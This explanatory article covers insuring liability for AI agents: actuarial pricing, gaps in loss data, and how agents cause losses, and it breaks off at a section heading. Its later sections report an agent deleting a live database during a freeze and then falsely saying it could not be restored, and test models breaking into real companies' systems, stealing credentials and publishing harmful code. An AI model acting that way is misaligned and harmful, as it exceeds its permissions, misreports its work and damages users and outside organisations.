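# Insuring liability for AI agents when past claims data do not describe the risk

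## What AI agents are and how liability insurance works

An AI agent is software that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps to reach it, and carries them out through other software with little or no human approval of each step. It may pay an invoice, delete a file, send a message or sign up for a service. Under a liability insurance contract, the policyholder pays a fee called the premium, and the insurer pays what the policyholder comes to owe other people for harm. Insurers set premiums largely from loss data, which are records of the causes, number and cost of past claims. Most of those records predate software that could act this way.

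### From chatbot to agent

The core of a current AI agent is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate replies to the text it receives. On its own, the model only returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding "scaffolding", ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as a payment system or a customer database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excludes chatbots, as well as document-search assistants that are not set up to act on their own.

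An online shop might use a customer-service agent that reads messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and edits customers' accounts. A plain chatbot on the same website could give a customer false information about refunds, but a person would still have to act before any money moved, whereas the agent can issue the refund itself. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, calls the danger of a wrong answer "information risk" and the danger of a wrong act "action risk". The difference matters to an insurer because a wrong act can cause a loss with no human decision in between. An AI model that scores job applicants is likewise not an agent unless it also controls what happens to them next.

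Zhu arranges AI systems on a scale of five levels, which the shop could climb one at a time:

1. An assistant drafts a reply, and an employee edits and sends it.
2. A tool-enabled copilot looks up the order and prepares the refund, and an employee approves it.
3. An autonomous digital agent issues the refund itself.
4. In a multi-agent system several agents divide the work, so that one talks to the customer while another checks for fraud and a third pays.
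5. A cyber-physical agent controls equipment, such as the robots in the shop's warehouse.

The scale combines how freely a system acts with how much it can reach. A warehouse robot that waits for a human to approve every movement is on the top level, but it may well be a smaller risk than a level-three agent with no limit on the refunds it can issue. Zhu's questions for underwriters (the people who decide whether an insurer accepts a risk, and on what terms) are more exact than the levels. They cover what authority the organisation has delegated, what controls and approvals apply, and which outside systems the agent can change. Judged this way, a model that is a modest risk as a drafting tool can be a serious risk inside a payment system.

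### The parties behind an agent

The four parties behind the shop's agent include the model provider and the application developer. The model provider trained the language model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The application developer built the customer-service product on that model, wrote the scaffolding and connected the payment tools. The paper's examples include Cursor, which makes a coding agent, and Harvey, which sells to law firms. "Developer" on its own covers both kinds of firm.

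The shop is the deployer because it put the agent to work and decides how large a refund the agent may issue. The customer who types a request is a user, and so is an employee who gives the agent instructions. One company can hold several of these roles. A model provider that sells a finished agent is also an application developer, and if it runs that agent on its own help desk, it is the deployer as well.

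An AI agent's mistake can cause a loss to the business that uses it or to someone else. If a shop's agent refunds $4,000 to a fraudster, the shop has lost its own money, which insurers call a first-party loss. If the agent changes the delivery address on the wrong account and a customer's order goes to a stranger, the customer has suffered the loss and may claim against the shop. This is a third-party loss, the only kind that liability insurance covers.

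### How a legal debt reaches an insurer

When a court finds the shop legally responsible for the customer's loss, or the shop settles the claim, the shop owes the customer money whether or not it has insurance. Under a liability policy, the insurer agrees to pay that debt, and typically the shop's lawyers, if the event falls within the policy's wording. After paying, the insurer may try to recover the money from someone else who was responsible, perhaps the application developer, under a right called subrogation.

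Liability claims can take years to settle. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter in an open actuarial textbook, gives five years as a typical time for medical malpractice. Policies therefore have to specify which date determines coverage. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happened during the policy period, however late the claim arrives, while a "claims-made" policy covers claims that arrive during the period. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, point out that the claims-made form shortens the period an insurer has to forecast and so reduces the risk of setting the wrong price. This is useful for insuring AI agents because the technology changes every few months.

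Businesses rarely hold a single policy against everything. Six types matter for agents:

- General liability insurance pays when the policyholder's operations injure someone or damage property, as when a customer trips over a box in the shop.
- Product liability insurance pays when something the policyholder made or sold causes injury or property damage.
- Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, network outages and extortion by hackers, including the policyholder's own recovery costs, and usually requires a security or privacy failure to set it off.
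- Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when a mistake in a technology product or service costs a client money. The application developer would buy it against a claim from the shop.
- Directors' and officers' insurance pays when someone sues a company's leaders for mismanagement or for misleading statements.
- Crime insurance repays the policyholder's own money after theft or fraud, for instance by a dishonest employee.

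Many policies of these types do not mention AI, and any protection they unintentionally provide for it is called silent cover.

### The basic calculation

An insurer does not know what a policy will cost when it sells it. The starting point for the price is the expected loss:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × severity

Exposure measures how much activity the insurer covers. Car insurers count it in vehicle-years, and an insurer covering the shop's agent could count the refund requests the agent handles. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim.

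Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Let one unit of exposure be 10,000 refund requests, and let the shop's agent handle 50,000 a year, which makes five units. If each unit produces 0.01 claims on average and a claim costs $20,000, the expected loss is 5 × 0.01 × $20,000, or $1,000 a year. The premium must also cover the insurer's costs and profit. *Premium Foundations* derives the usual formula:

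premium = (expected loss + fixed costs) ÷ (1 − variable cost share − profit share)

Variable costs, such as sales commission, rise with the premium. With fixed costs of $125 per policy, variable costs at 20% of the premium and profit at 5%, the shop pays $1,125 ÷ 0.75 = $1,500. The hard part is knowing the 0.01 and the $20,000, which normally come from loss data.

A shop with a 5% chance of a $20,000 claim each year has an expected annual loss of $1,000, but in any one year it will almost certainly lose either nothing or $20,000. An insurer with 1,000 such shops can predict its average loss per shop much more accurately. If each shop has at most one claim a year and the claims are independent, the insurer should expect 50 claims costing $1 million, and in about nineteen years out of twenty the number will fall between 37 and 63. The standard deviation of the average loss per shop drops from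 about $4,360 for one shop to about $138 for 1,000. Because of this effect, known as the law of large numbers, an insurer can cover a shop for less than most shops would need to set aside on their own.

Claims in real pools are spread unevenly across policyholders. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, describes a Wisconsin fund that insures the property of local governments. In 2010 it had 1,110 policyholders and 1,377 claims, an average of 1.24 each, but almost 64% of the policyholders had no claim and one had 239. An insurer needs many policy-years of data before it can put much trust in an average from a pool like that.

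The arithmetic also depends on the shops' claims being independent. If all 1,000 shops use the same model, and the only danger is a faulty update that has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20,000 claim at every shop at once, the expected loss per shop is still $1,000. But the insurer pays nothing in most years, and about one year in twenty it owes $20 million against $1.5 million of premiums, a shortfall that grows with each shop it adds.

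Insurers reduce what they pay in several ways. A deductible is the part of each loss the policyholder pays, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay, often for all claims in a year combined. With a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays $15,000 of a $20,000 claim, and its expected loss on the shop falls from $1,000 to $750. If the policy also has a $100,000 limit and a court awards $250,000, the insurer pays $100,000 and the shop must pay the other $150,000.

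Insurers also buy insurance from reinsurers. In a quota-share arrangement, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of the claims. Under excess-of-loss cover, it pays only the part of the losses above an agreed amount. Either can keep an insurer solvent through a bad year, though the reinsurer must also estimate how likely such a year is.

### When a risk is insurable

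Insurers and economists often judge new risks against nine conditions that Berliner set out in 1982. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, state them compactly:

| Group | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of losses | Losses are independent of one another and predictable |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it |
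| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Loss events are numerous enough to estimate and pool |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Policyholders do not know, or control, too much that the insurer cannot see |
| Market | Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | High enough for customers to accept |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover fits the values of society and does not reward crime |
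| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover |

Few risks clearly meet all nine criteria, so the list is more useful for finding what makes a risk hard to insure than for ruling on whether it can be insured. Biener and colleagues applied it to cyber risk and found the size of losses manageable. They worried that losses at different firms might be linked, that data were scarce, and that insurers could see too little of what their customers did.

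Ten years later, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the same conditions to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. They gave their worst ratings to maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They also say that such ratings are subjective, and they rated generative AI in general, treating agents only as a coming development. Still, information asymmetry is a serious problem in both assessments, and it takes two forms.

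Adverse selection happens before the sale, when an insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose two shops use the same agent. One requires an employee to approve any refund above $100, and its expected loss is $400 a year. The other has no such rule, and its expected loss is $1,600. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both the average, $1,000. The careful shop declines because the price is too high for its risk, so the insurer covers only the careless shop, at $600 below its expected loss. With a larger pool of customers, raising the price would drive away the most careful of those who remain.

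Jia and colleagues found a hint of adverse selection in a February 2025 survey of 600 people in six countries who had a say in their firms' insurance decisions. Firms that used generative AI more often, or had already suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for cover. The evidence is thin because the survey measured beliefs about existing cover and stated willingness to pay, and heavy users have more to insure anyway. Higher demand from riskier firms is adverse selection only if the insurer cannot observe the extra risk and charge for it.

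Moral hazard arises after the sale. Once insured, the careful shop may drop its $100 rule, because approvals take staff time and the insurer now pays for most mistakes. Insurers usually respond with deductibles and limits, which leave part of every large loss with the policyholder. Carrier Management (2016), a trade publication, reported that cyber insurers use both, and that they try to reduce adverse selection with audits before the sale, questionnaires and security certificates. Jia and colleagues suggest writing similar checks into AI policies, such as compulsory audits of the model or restrictions on its use. For the shop, the useful check would be whether the $100 rule is still switched on nine months into the policy.

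### What counts as pre-LLM loss data

"Pre-LLM loss data" means claims that arose before systems built on language models were in wide use, and later claims that insurers recorded in categories designed before then. Wide use has no sharp starting date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In business surveys that Jia and colleagues cite, 33% of firms used generative AI in at least one function in 2023, 65% in early 2024 and 71% in 2025. Those figures count any generative AI, and agents that act on their own came into business use later than chatbots.

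Biener and colleagues' study shows how older categories classify cyber losses. They searched a database of 22,075 operational losses reported between 1971 and 2009, found 994 that involved cyber risk, and sorted them by cause: 903 under actions of people, 37 under systems and technical failure, 41 under failed internal processes and 13 under external events. If a shop's AI agent paid a refund because a customer's message led it to ignore the rules, three of these four headings would fit, because the customer acted deliberately, the software wrongly approved the request, and the shop had no approval step. Whichever heading the claims handler picks, the file may never record that an agent made the payment. Zhu warns of this loss of evidence if insurers put early agent claims under general cyber or E&O headings.

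## Why past claims do not predict agent losses

An underwriter who wants to know how often agents like the shop's cause claims, and what those claims cost, can look in four places: cyber insurance claims, the VERIS Community Database (VCDB) of publicly reported security incidents, technology E&O claims, and public databases of AI incidents. Each contains something useful, but none gives both the number of agent claims and the amount of agent activity that produced them.

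### What the existing records contain

Cyber claims files are the most detailed on cost. They split a loss into parts such as forensic investigation, system recovery, legal fees and lost business. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that lost business is commonly the largest part. But cyber cover usually depends on a security failure, so damage that an agent does with access its deployer gave it may never appear in these files. Insurers have also kept most of the files to themselves. US law lets them pool claims data, but the major cyber insurers did not set up a shared body for this, CyberAcuView, until 2021, as Trout and colleagues recount.

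VCDB is a public database whose contributors code each incident by who acted, what they did, which assets they affected, and whether data lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) matches 10,037 of these incidents to a list of ways an agent could cause a loss, such as exposing private data or changing records without authority. All but one incident fitted the list. However, 93.1% involved exposed data or secrets and only 26.6% involved disrupted operations (one incident can count under both). Breach-notification laws probably explain much of this difference, because they force firms to announce leaks of personal data, while a firm whose software deletes its own files can often keep quiet. Xu and colleagues use VCDB only to check that their list of loss types is complete, and they warn against using it to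 estimate how often agent claims will occur.

Technology E&O claims are closer to agent losses, because they concern mistakes in a service rather than attacks on it. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes a market in which a technology company can buy a standard E&O policy with an added AI clause, priced on revenue, headcount, industry and prior claims, without anyone assessing how the model behaves. When claims come in, the insurer therefore has no data on the model's behavior to relate them to. Older E&O claims also mostly concern software that does one job and gives the same output for the same input, whereas an agent takes open-ended instructions and may act differently on two identical requests.

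The best-known public collection of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and volunteers. It does at least record AI systems as a cause. Trout and colleagues consider such databases to contain too little information for pricing, and note that some entries describe diffuse social harms that nobody could sue over. Many losses also never reach these databases, because firms settle disputes privately and because an agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results that even its deployer does not notice.

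| Record | Agent's permissions | Model version | Volume of use | Dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber claims | Not a standard field | Not a standard field | Policyholder's revenue, not agent activity | Yes, for insured losses |
| VCDB | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Technology E&O claims | Not a standard field | Not a standard field | Revenue and headcount | Yes, for insured losses |
| Public AI incident databases | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Rarely |

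The empty cells matter because they cover the features on which agents differ most. A refund agent with a $100 ceiling and one with no ceiling would look the same in all four records. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database with fields for the underlying model, product version, estimated loss, root cause and tool-call logs. Their preliminary list omits volume of use, which would have to be collected separately from incident reports because it must include agents that caused no incident. Other fields may be hard to fill in even when someone asks for the information. Li, writing as a casualty actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says that agents' thin audit trails and unpredictable behavior define the pricing problem.

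### No category for the event

An insurer that files the shop's mistaken refund under "employee error" loses evidence about agents and raises the apparent error rate of human staff. It may then charge higher premiums to firms that use no agents.

Erin Kenneally, who runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, has tried to measure how badly AI losses fit the cyber model. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that she coded 357 public AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. For 329 of them, or 92%, she found no standard cyber control that would plausibly have stopped the harm or much reduced it. Such controls would have helped partly in the other 28. Multi-factor login checks who is acting and patching closes known holes, but neither can establish that a decision by an authorised system is correct or within its authority.

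The 92% figure is not an estimate for agents. Kenneally did the coding herself and has a product to sell, and public AI incident lists include many events that cyber controls were not meant to stop, such as fabricated citations in court filings. The finding is still relevant to the questions cyber insurers ask. An applicant's answers about passwords and patches help an underwriter predict break-ins, but they are probably little help in predicting whether a refund agent will pay the wrong person.

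### No count of exposure

Suppose an insurer can identify which claims involve agents, and the number rises from 10 to 38 in two years. Agents may have become more dangerous, or customers may be using more of them. The insurer cannot tell which without data on how much customers use them.

Trout and colleagues made a rough comparison of two indices for 2023 to 2025. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI systems and employs the paper's lead author. Each index is an average of several data series that AIUC scaled to their starting values.

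The incident index has four parts:

- reports in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI;
- OpenAI's disclosures of content notices, moderation actions and reports to a US child-protection centre;
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports to the same centre;
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which AIUC counted 173 in the three years.

The usage index combines user numbers for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the total volume of text that models processed, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

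From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew about 100% a year, to 3.77 times its initial level, while the usage index grew about 350% a year, to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

At these growth rates, an insurer that charges by revenue would see almost four times as many incidents from customers whose premiums had hardly moved, while one that charges by use would see premiums grow much faster than incidents. Trout and colleagues therefore want premiums to depend on AI usage as well as revenue or headcount. They add that, in the experience of AIUC's partners, a firm's usage tends to jump when it moves from a pilot to production.

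AIUC tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time. With one series removed, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its starting value, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions tested. It rose steeply in the version that left out both the incident database and the lawsuits and kept only the companies' own disclosures. AIUC reasonably attributes this partly to missing 2023 data, but the exception also shows that the fall depends on two sources with serious gaps. The incident database is affected by press attention, so it records more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer once failures become routine. AIUC suspects that the second effect, growing underreporting, is much larger, which would exaggerate the fall.

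Company disclosures, by contrast, tend to overstate harm, because a firm that spends more on detection finds more violations and the counts include harm that the firm prevented. The paper compares a company's incidents with its own usage only once. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so moderation figures per message fell by about 12%. Nobody can say how much improved detection affected these figures.

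The larger difficulty for an insurer is that the index counts banned accounts and reports of illegal images, which are not insurance claims. Most of the usage is also people chatting with a model rather than agents acting for businesses. With only three annual data points as well, the fall is weak evidence that AI use in general is going wrong less often, and an insurer cannot use it to estimate how often refund agents will cause claims.

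It also leaves out severity, which Trout and colleagues argue in the same paper is increasing. They cite a series of public cases, starting with an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022, followed by a company's 2025 suit over tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, and then wrongful-death suits that could settle for millions each. They also cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

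The cases are suggestive, but they were hand-picked, several are unproven, and most concern what a chatbot told people rather than what an agent did. If the number of incidents almost quadruples, the worst losses will tend to be larger even if the distribution of losses has not changed. Fewer incidents per unit of use could also offset larger losses per incident. If incidents per unit of use did fall by 80%, the average loss would have to grow about fivefold to bring the expected loss per unit of use back to its earlier level. No public data show whether the average loss has grown that much.

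### A risk that changes before the claims mature

Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it doubles three times during a one-year policy, so by the policy's last day the newest agents could handle tasks eight times as long as on its first. Before an insurer can use that year's claims to set prices, it has to wait for the year to end, for customers to report and settle their claims, and for its actuaries to revise the prices. If that takes three years from the start of the policy, task length will have doubled nine times, and the newest agents could handle tasks 512 times as long as when the policy began.

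The usual measure of an AI agent's capability is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon does not measure risk, because it leaves out the cost of failures. A more capable agent may issue fewer wrong refunds for a shop, but the shop may respond by letting it negotiate with suppliers, so the expected loss could go up or down.

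The trend has held up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

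METR has also warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A task 512 times that long would take a person about four years of full-time work, far longer than any task in METR's set. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress is continuing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

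The work agents do may be changing more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Insurers cover real work, so this comparison is a good reason to distrust the factor of 512. But even a capability that doubled only once a year would grow eightfold in three years.

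Fast change has one advantage for insurers. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 8 months, compared with roughly 10 years for cars. They expect frequent rebuilding to remove hidden flaws before those flaws can produce claims for decades, as some toxic products have. Evidence about agents will therefore arrive sooner than evidence about most new technologies, but many customers will already have replaced the product it describes.

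### Losses that are not independent

Past claims for professional mistakes come mostly from people who err independently. If one bookkeeper misreads an invoice, other bookkeepers are no more likely to misread theirs. Agents share models, so a flaw in one model can cause mistakes at many firms. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Staff at different firms also share weaknesses, such as falling for fraudulent emails, but nobody can change all of them overnight the way a provider can update a model.

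Older claims data cannot show how often a weakness shared by many AI agents will cause failures, or how many policyholders each failure will affect. Several years without such a failure could mean that the agents have no shared weakness, or that they have one that nothing has triggered yet.

### How little a clean record proves

Even if insurers fixed their categories and counted exposure properly, small numbers would hold them back. Take an insurer that has covered 300 comparable agents for a year without a claim. If claims arrive independently at a constant rate *f* per agent-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* agent-years is:

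chance of no claims = e^(−*n* × *f*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *n* × *f* = 3.0, and so:

upper bound on frequency = 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, an insurer that has seen no claims in 300 agent-years can be about 95% confident that the true claim rate is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1% a year. If each claim would cost $1 million, the expected annual loss per agent could be anything from near zero to $10,000. The insurer therefore cannot tell whether an annual premium of $500 per agent is more than enough or ruinously low.

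The upper bound falls slowly as years without claims accumulate. Lowering it to $1,000 per agent takes 3,000 agent-years without a claim, and lowering it to $100 takes 30,000. A single claim in 300 agent-years raises the upper bound on the annual claim rate to about 1.6%, or $16,000 per agent. The calculation also assumes each claim costs $1 million, although an insurer with no claims has no data on severity either.

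How much a clean year across 300 agents shows depends heavily on whether the agents are comparable and fail independently. If all 300 ran on one version of one model, the year may show little more than that nothing triggered a serious fault in that version. For estimating the risk of shared faults, that is closer to one observation than to 300.

### Credibility weighting

Actuaries have a standard answer to thin data, which is to blend it with experience from a related business. The weight on the insurer's own data, *Z*, is called its credibility:

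estimated frequency = *Z* × own frequency + (1 − *Z*) × related frequency

One common rule gives full weight (*Z* = 1) to data containing at least 1,082 claims. With 1,082 independent claims, the observed frequency has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true one. With fewer claims, *Z* = √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is the number of claims.

Suppose an insurer has seen 12 claims in 1,200 agent-years, a frequency of 1%, and its technology E&O business has a frequency of 0.4%. The weight on the agent data is *Z* = √(12 ÷ 1,082), or about 0.11, and the blended estimate is about 0.46%. Almost 90% of the weight goes to E&O customers whose software mostly did not act on its own. The blended estimate is therefore unreliable if those customers' claims are a poor guide to claims involving agents.

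In an ordinary line of business, an insurer with too few claims can wait for more. At a frequency of 1% a year, 1,082 claims would require about 108,000 agent-years of data, which a large insurer might collect over several years. But combining those years works only if the claim frequency stays about the same. Suppose the true frequency is 0.5% in the first year, 1% in the second and 2% in the third, with the same number of agents each year. The average is about 1.2%. If the frequency doubles again to 4% in the fourth year, an insurer that bases its price on the average will charge less than a third of what it needs. Having ten times as many agents in the data would only make the insurer more confident in the 1.2%. When the frequency is falling, the same averaging makes the price too high and drives customers away.

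Actuaries can discard old years, but that leaves less data. If the 12 claims were spread evenly over three years, keeping only the latest year would leave four claims and cut *Z* to about 0.06. Actuaries can also project a trend, as they do for rising medical costs. This works when the trend is steady, but an agent's claim frequency could jump with one model release and drop again after a patch.

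### What insurers can carry over

Some insurers think the novelty is overstated. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". She said that when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses still fall within a cyber policy. Trout and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that agent risk is more than an extension of cyber risk. Four QBE employees are among that paper's contributors, although the paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

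QBE has a good point about costs. If an agent exposes customer records, the shop still has to investigate, notify people and pay lawyers, and these bills depend little on whether a hacker, an employee or an agent was at fault. Older data also include losses from software that acted by itself, such as the $460 million that the broker Knight Capital lost in 2012 through faulty automated trading. Xu and colleagues checked the scale of their severity estimates against 31 public losses, including Knight Capital's. These losses range from $812 for the airline chatbot's mistake to a projected $2.3 billion for the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payments company.

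Insurers should reuse past costs for each kind of damage rather than the average cost of a claim, because the average depends on the mix of claims. Suppose 90% of a cyber insurer's claims cost $50,000 and 10% cost $1 million. The average is $145,000. If agents cause the same two kinds of loss in a 70:30 ratio, the average rises to $335,000, although neither kind has become more expensive. The size of a loss also depends on what the agent has the authority to do. In the customer profiles for their simulations, Xu and colleagues assumed that the average asset at stake was $2,000 for a customer whose agent mostly looks things up and $250,000 for one whose agent handles financial operations.

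Frequency is much harder to transfer. The amplifier argument does not help, because if AI amplifies known risks, the new frequency is the old one multiplied by a factor that past claims do not contain. The old rate is most useful where an agent has changed the work least. A human error rate is a fair starting point if an employee still reads and sends every reply that a model drafts, but not once the agent issues refunds alone. The amplifier view also covers only losses that end in a conventional cyber incident, and Claims Journal reports that some insurers may classify a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

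Some of what insurers know about correlated losses also applies to agents. Cyber insurers have modelled failures of the big cloud companies for years, and most agents run on the same clouds. But they have no comparable history for a faulty model update, or for one hidden instruction that works on thousands of agents at once.

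## How AI agents cause losses

A loss caused by an AI agent usually develops in six steps. Someone sets a goal, the agent plans, its permissions limit what it can reach, it calls a tool, the call changes something outside the agent, and somebody finds out. Suppose the shop's manager tells the refund agent to clear the backlog by tonight. The agent skips checking the photographs of damaged goods because that takes longest. It has permission to issue refunds, so it calls the payment tool 400 times and pays out $30,000, an average of $75 per refund. Nobody notices until the bookkeeper compares refunds with returned goods at the end of the month.

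Ordinary software, an employee or a hacker could empty the same account, but in different ways:

| Step | Ordinary software | Employee | Hacker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A programmer writes it in code | A manager explains it, and experience fills the gaps | Theft, extortion or damage | A user writes it in ordinary language, often without stating the limits |
| Plan | The same steps every time | Varies, but colleagues can ask about it | Secret | New for each task, and may differ between identical requests |
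| Permission | Narrow | Broad, but the employee answers for misusing it | Stolen or tricked out of someone | Given by the deployer, often broader than the task needs |
| Tool call | Fast and repetitive | Slow enough for second thoughts | Fast, but security software looks for it | Fast, varied and apparently authorised |
| Outside effect | One error, repeated | Usually one error at a time | Whatever serves the attacker | Anything the permissions reach |
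| Discovery | Often a crash or error message | A colleague notices, or the employee owns up | An alarm or a ransom note | Often late, because the records show normal work |

The agent made 400 payments that evening. An employee who skipped the photographs might have handled 40 requests in that time, and might first have asked whether skipping them was all right. A hacker would have had to break in, but the agent used an approved account and its transactions were valid, so neither the payment system nor the security software would normally block them.

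### Two agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. By Lemkin's public account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, offered a refund and said the company would separate development and live databases. Neither man published a dollar figure for the damage.

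Lemkin had stated the freeze only in his conversation with the agent. The agent could still write to the live database, so nothing blocked the command. The backup kept the loss small, and an insurer could have asked about backups without knowing anything about language models. The agent's false report could have made the loss larger, because a customer who believed it might have paid to rebuild the data.

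OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on a user's own computer and connects to email and messaging accounts. In February 2026 it deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Li calls the act "autonomous, immediate, and irreversible". Yue wrote that she had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It had done so on a small test inbox, but her real inbox held more text than the model could process at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

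Yue's agent lost an instruction because the real inbox was large, which would not happen with an employee. Yue had learned little about how the agent would handle that inbox from the trial on a small one, and an underwriter may learn equally little from a deployer's successful pilot if the live system is much bigger. Xu and colleagues list deleted databases and wiped home directories among the losses that coding agents caused through single tool calls in 2025 and 2026.

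### Agents outside their test environments

Lemkin and Yue had chosen to use the agents that deleted their data, but in July 2026 AI developers began to disclose cases in which agents had entered the systems of unrelated companies.

OpenAI announced on July 21 that several of its models had left a closed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over five days an agent broke into several outside computers on the way, apparently looking for the answers to its test. OpenAI called this a "significant security incident", according to PBS.

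Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that six had ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's instructions stated that the network had no internet connection, but it had one because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the tests.

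- In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and the attack continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to reach more of its systems.
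- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the search had missed and which came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An annual policy can easily expire in the seven months between January and August, so cover for a loss like this may depend on whether the policy is an occurrence or a claims-made one.

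Anthropic's account of the cause also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behavior and its developer's intentions). In September it called the models' actions misaligned. Its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic also reported that the models kept to their assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they had done, and it thinks such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The cause matters a great deal to an insurer because a deployer can check a network connection before switching an agent on, but a fault in the model is present for every customer that uses it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter the company has since built, which blocks such actions before the tool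 call runs and alerts a person.

These tests are weak evidence of how often business agents will do the same, because the models had orders to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. The rate also varies widely between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the same kind of exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July review. The two counts use different models and different definitions of an incident, but much of the gap probably comes from what the agents could reach.

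Claims Journal names Meta as a third developer whose agents escaped a test environment and attacked companies, but it does not describe the case. It says that the three developers' incidents caused no reported damage. The affected companies may still have lost money, because a company whose credentials have leaked has to investigate the leak and replace the credentials. None of them has published a figure for such losses.

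### Forms that reached real offices

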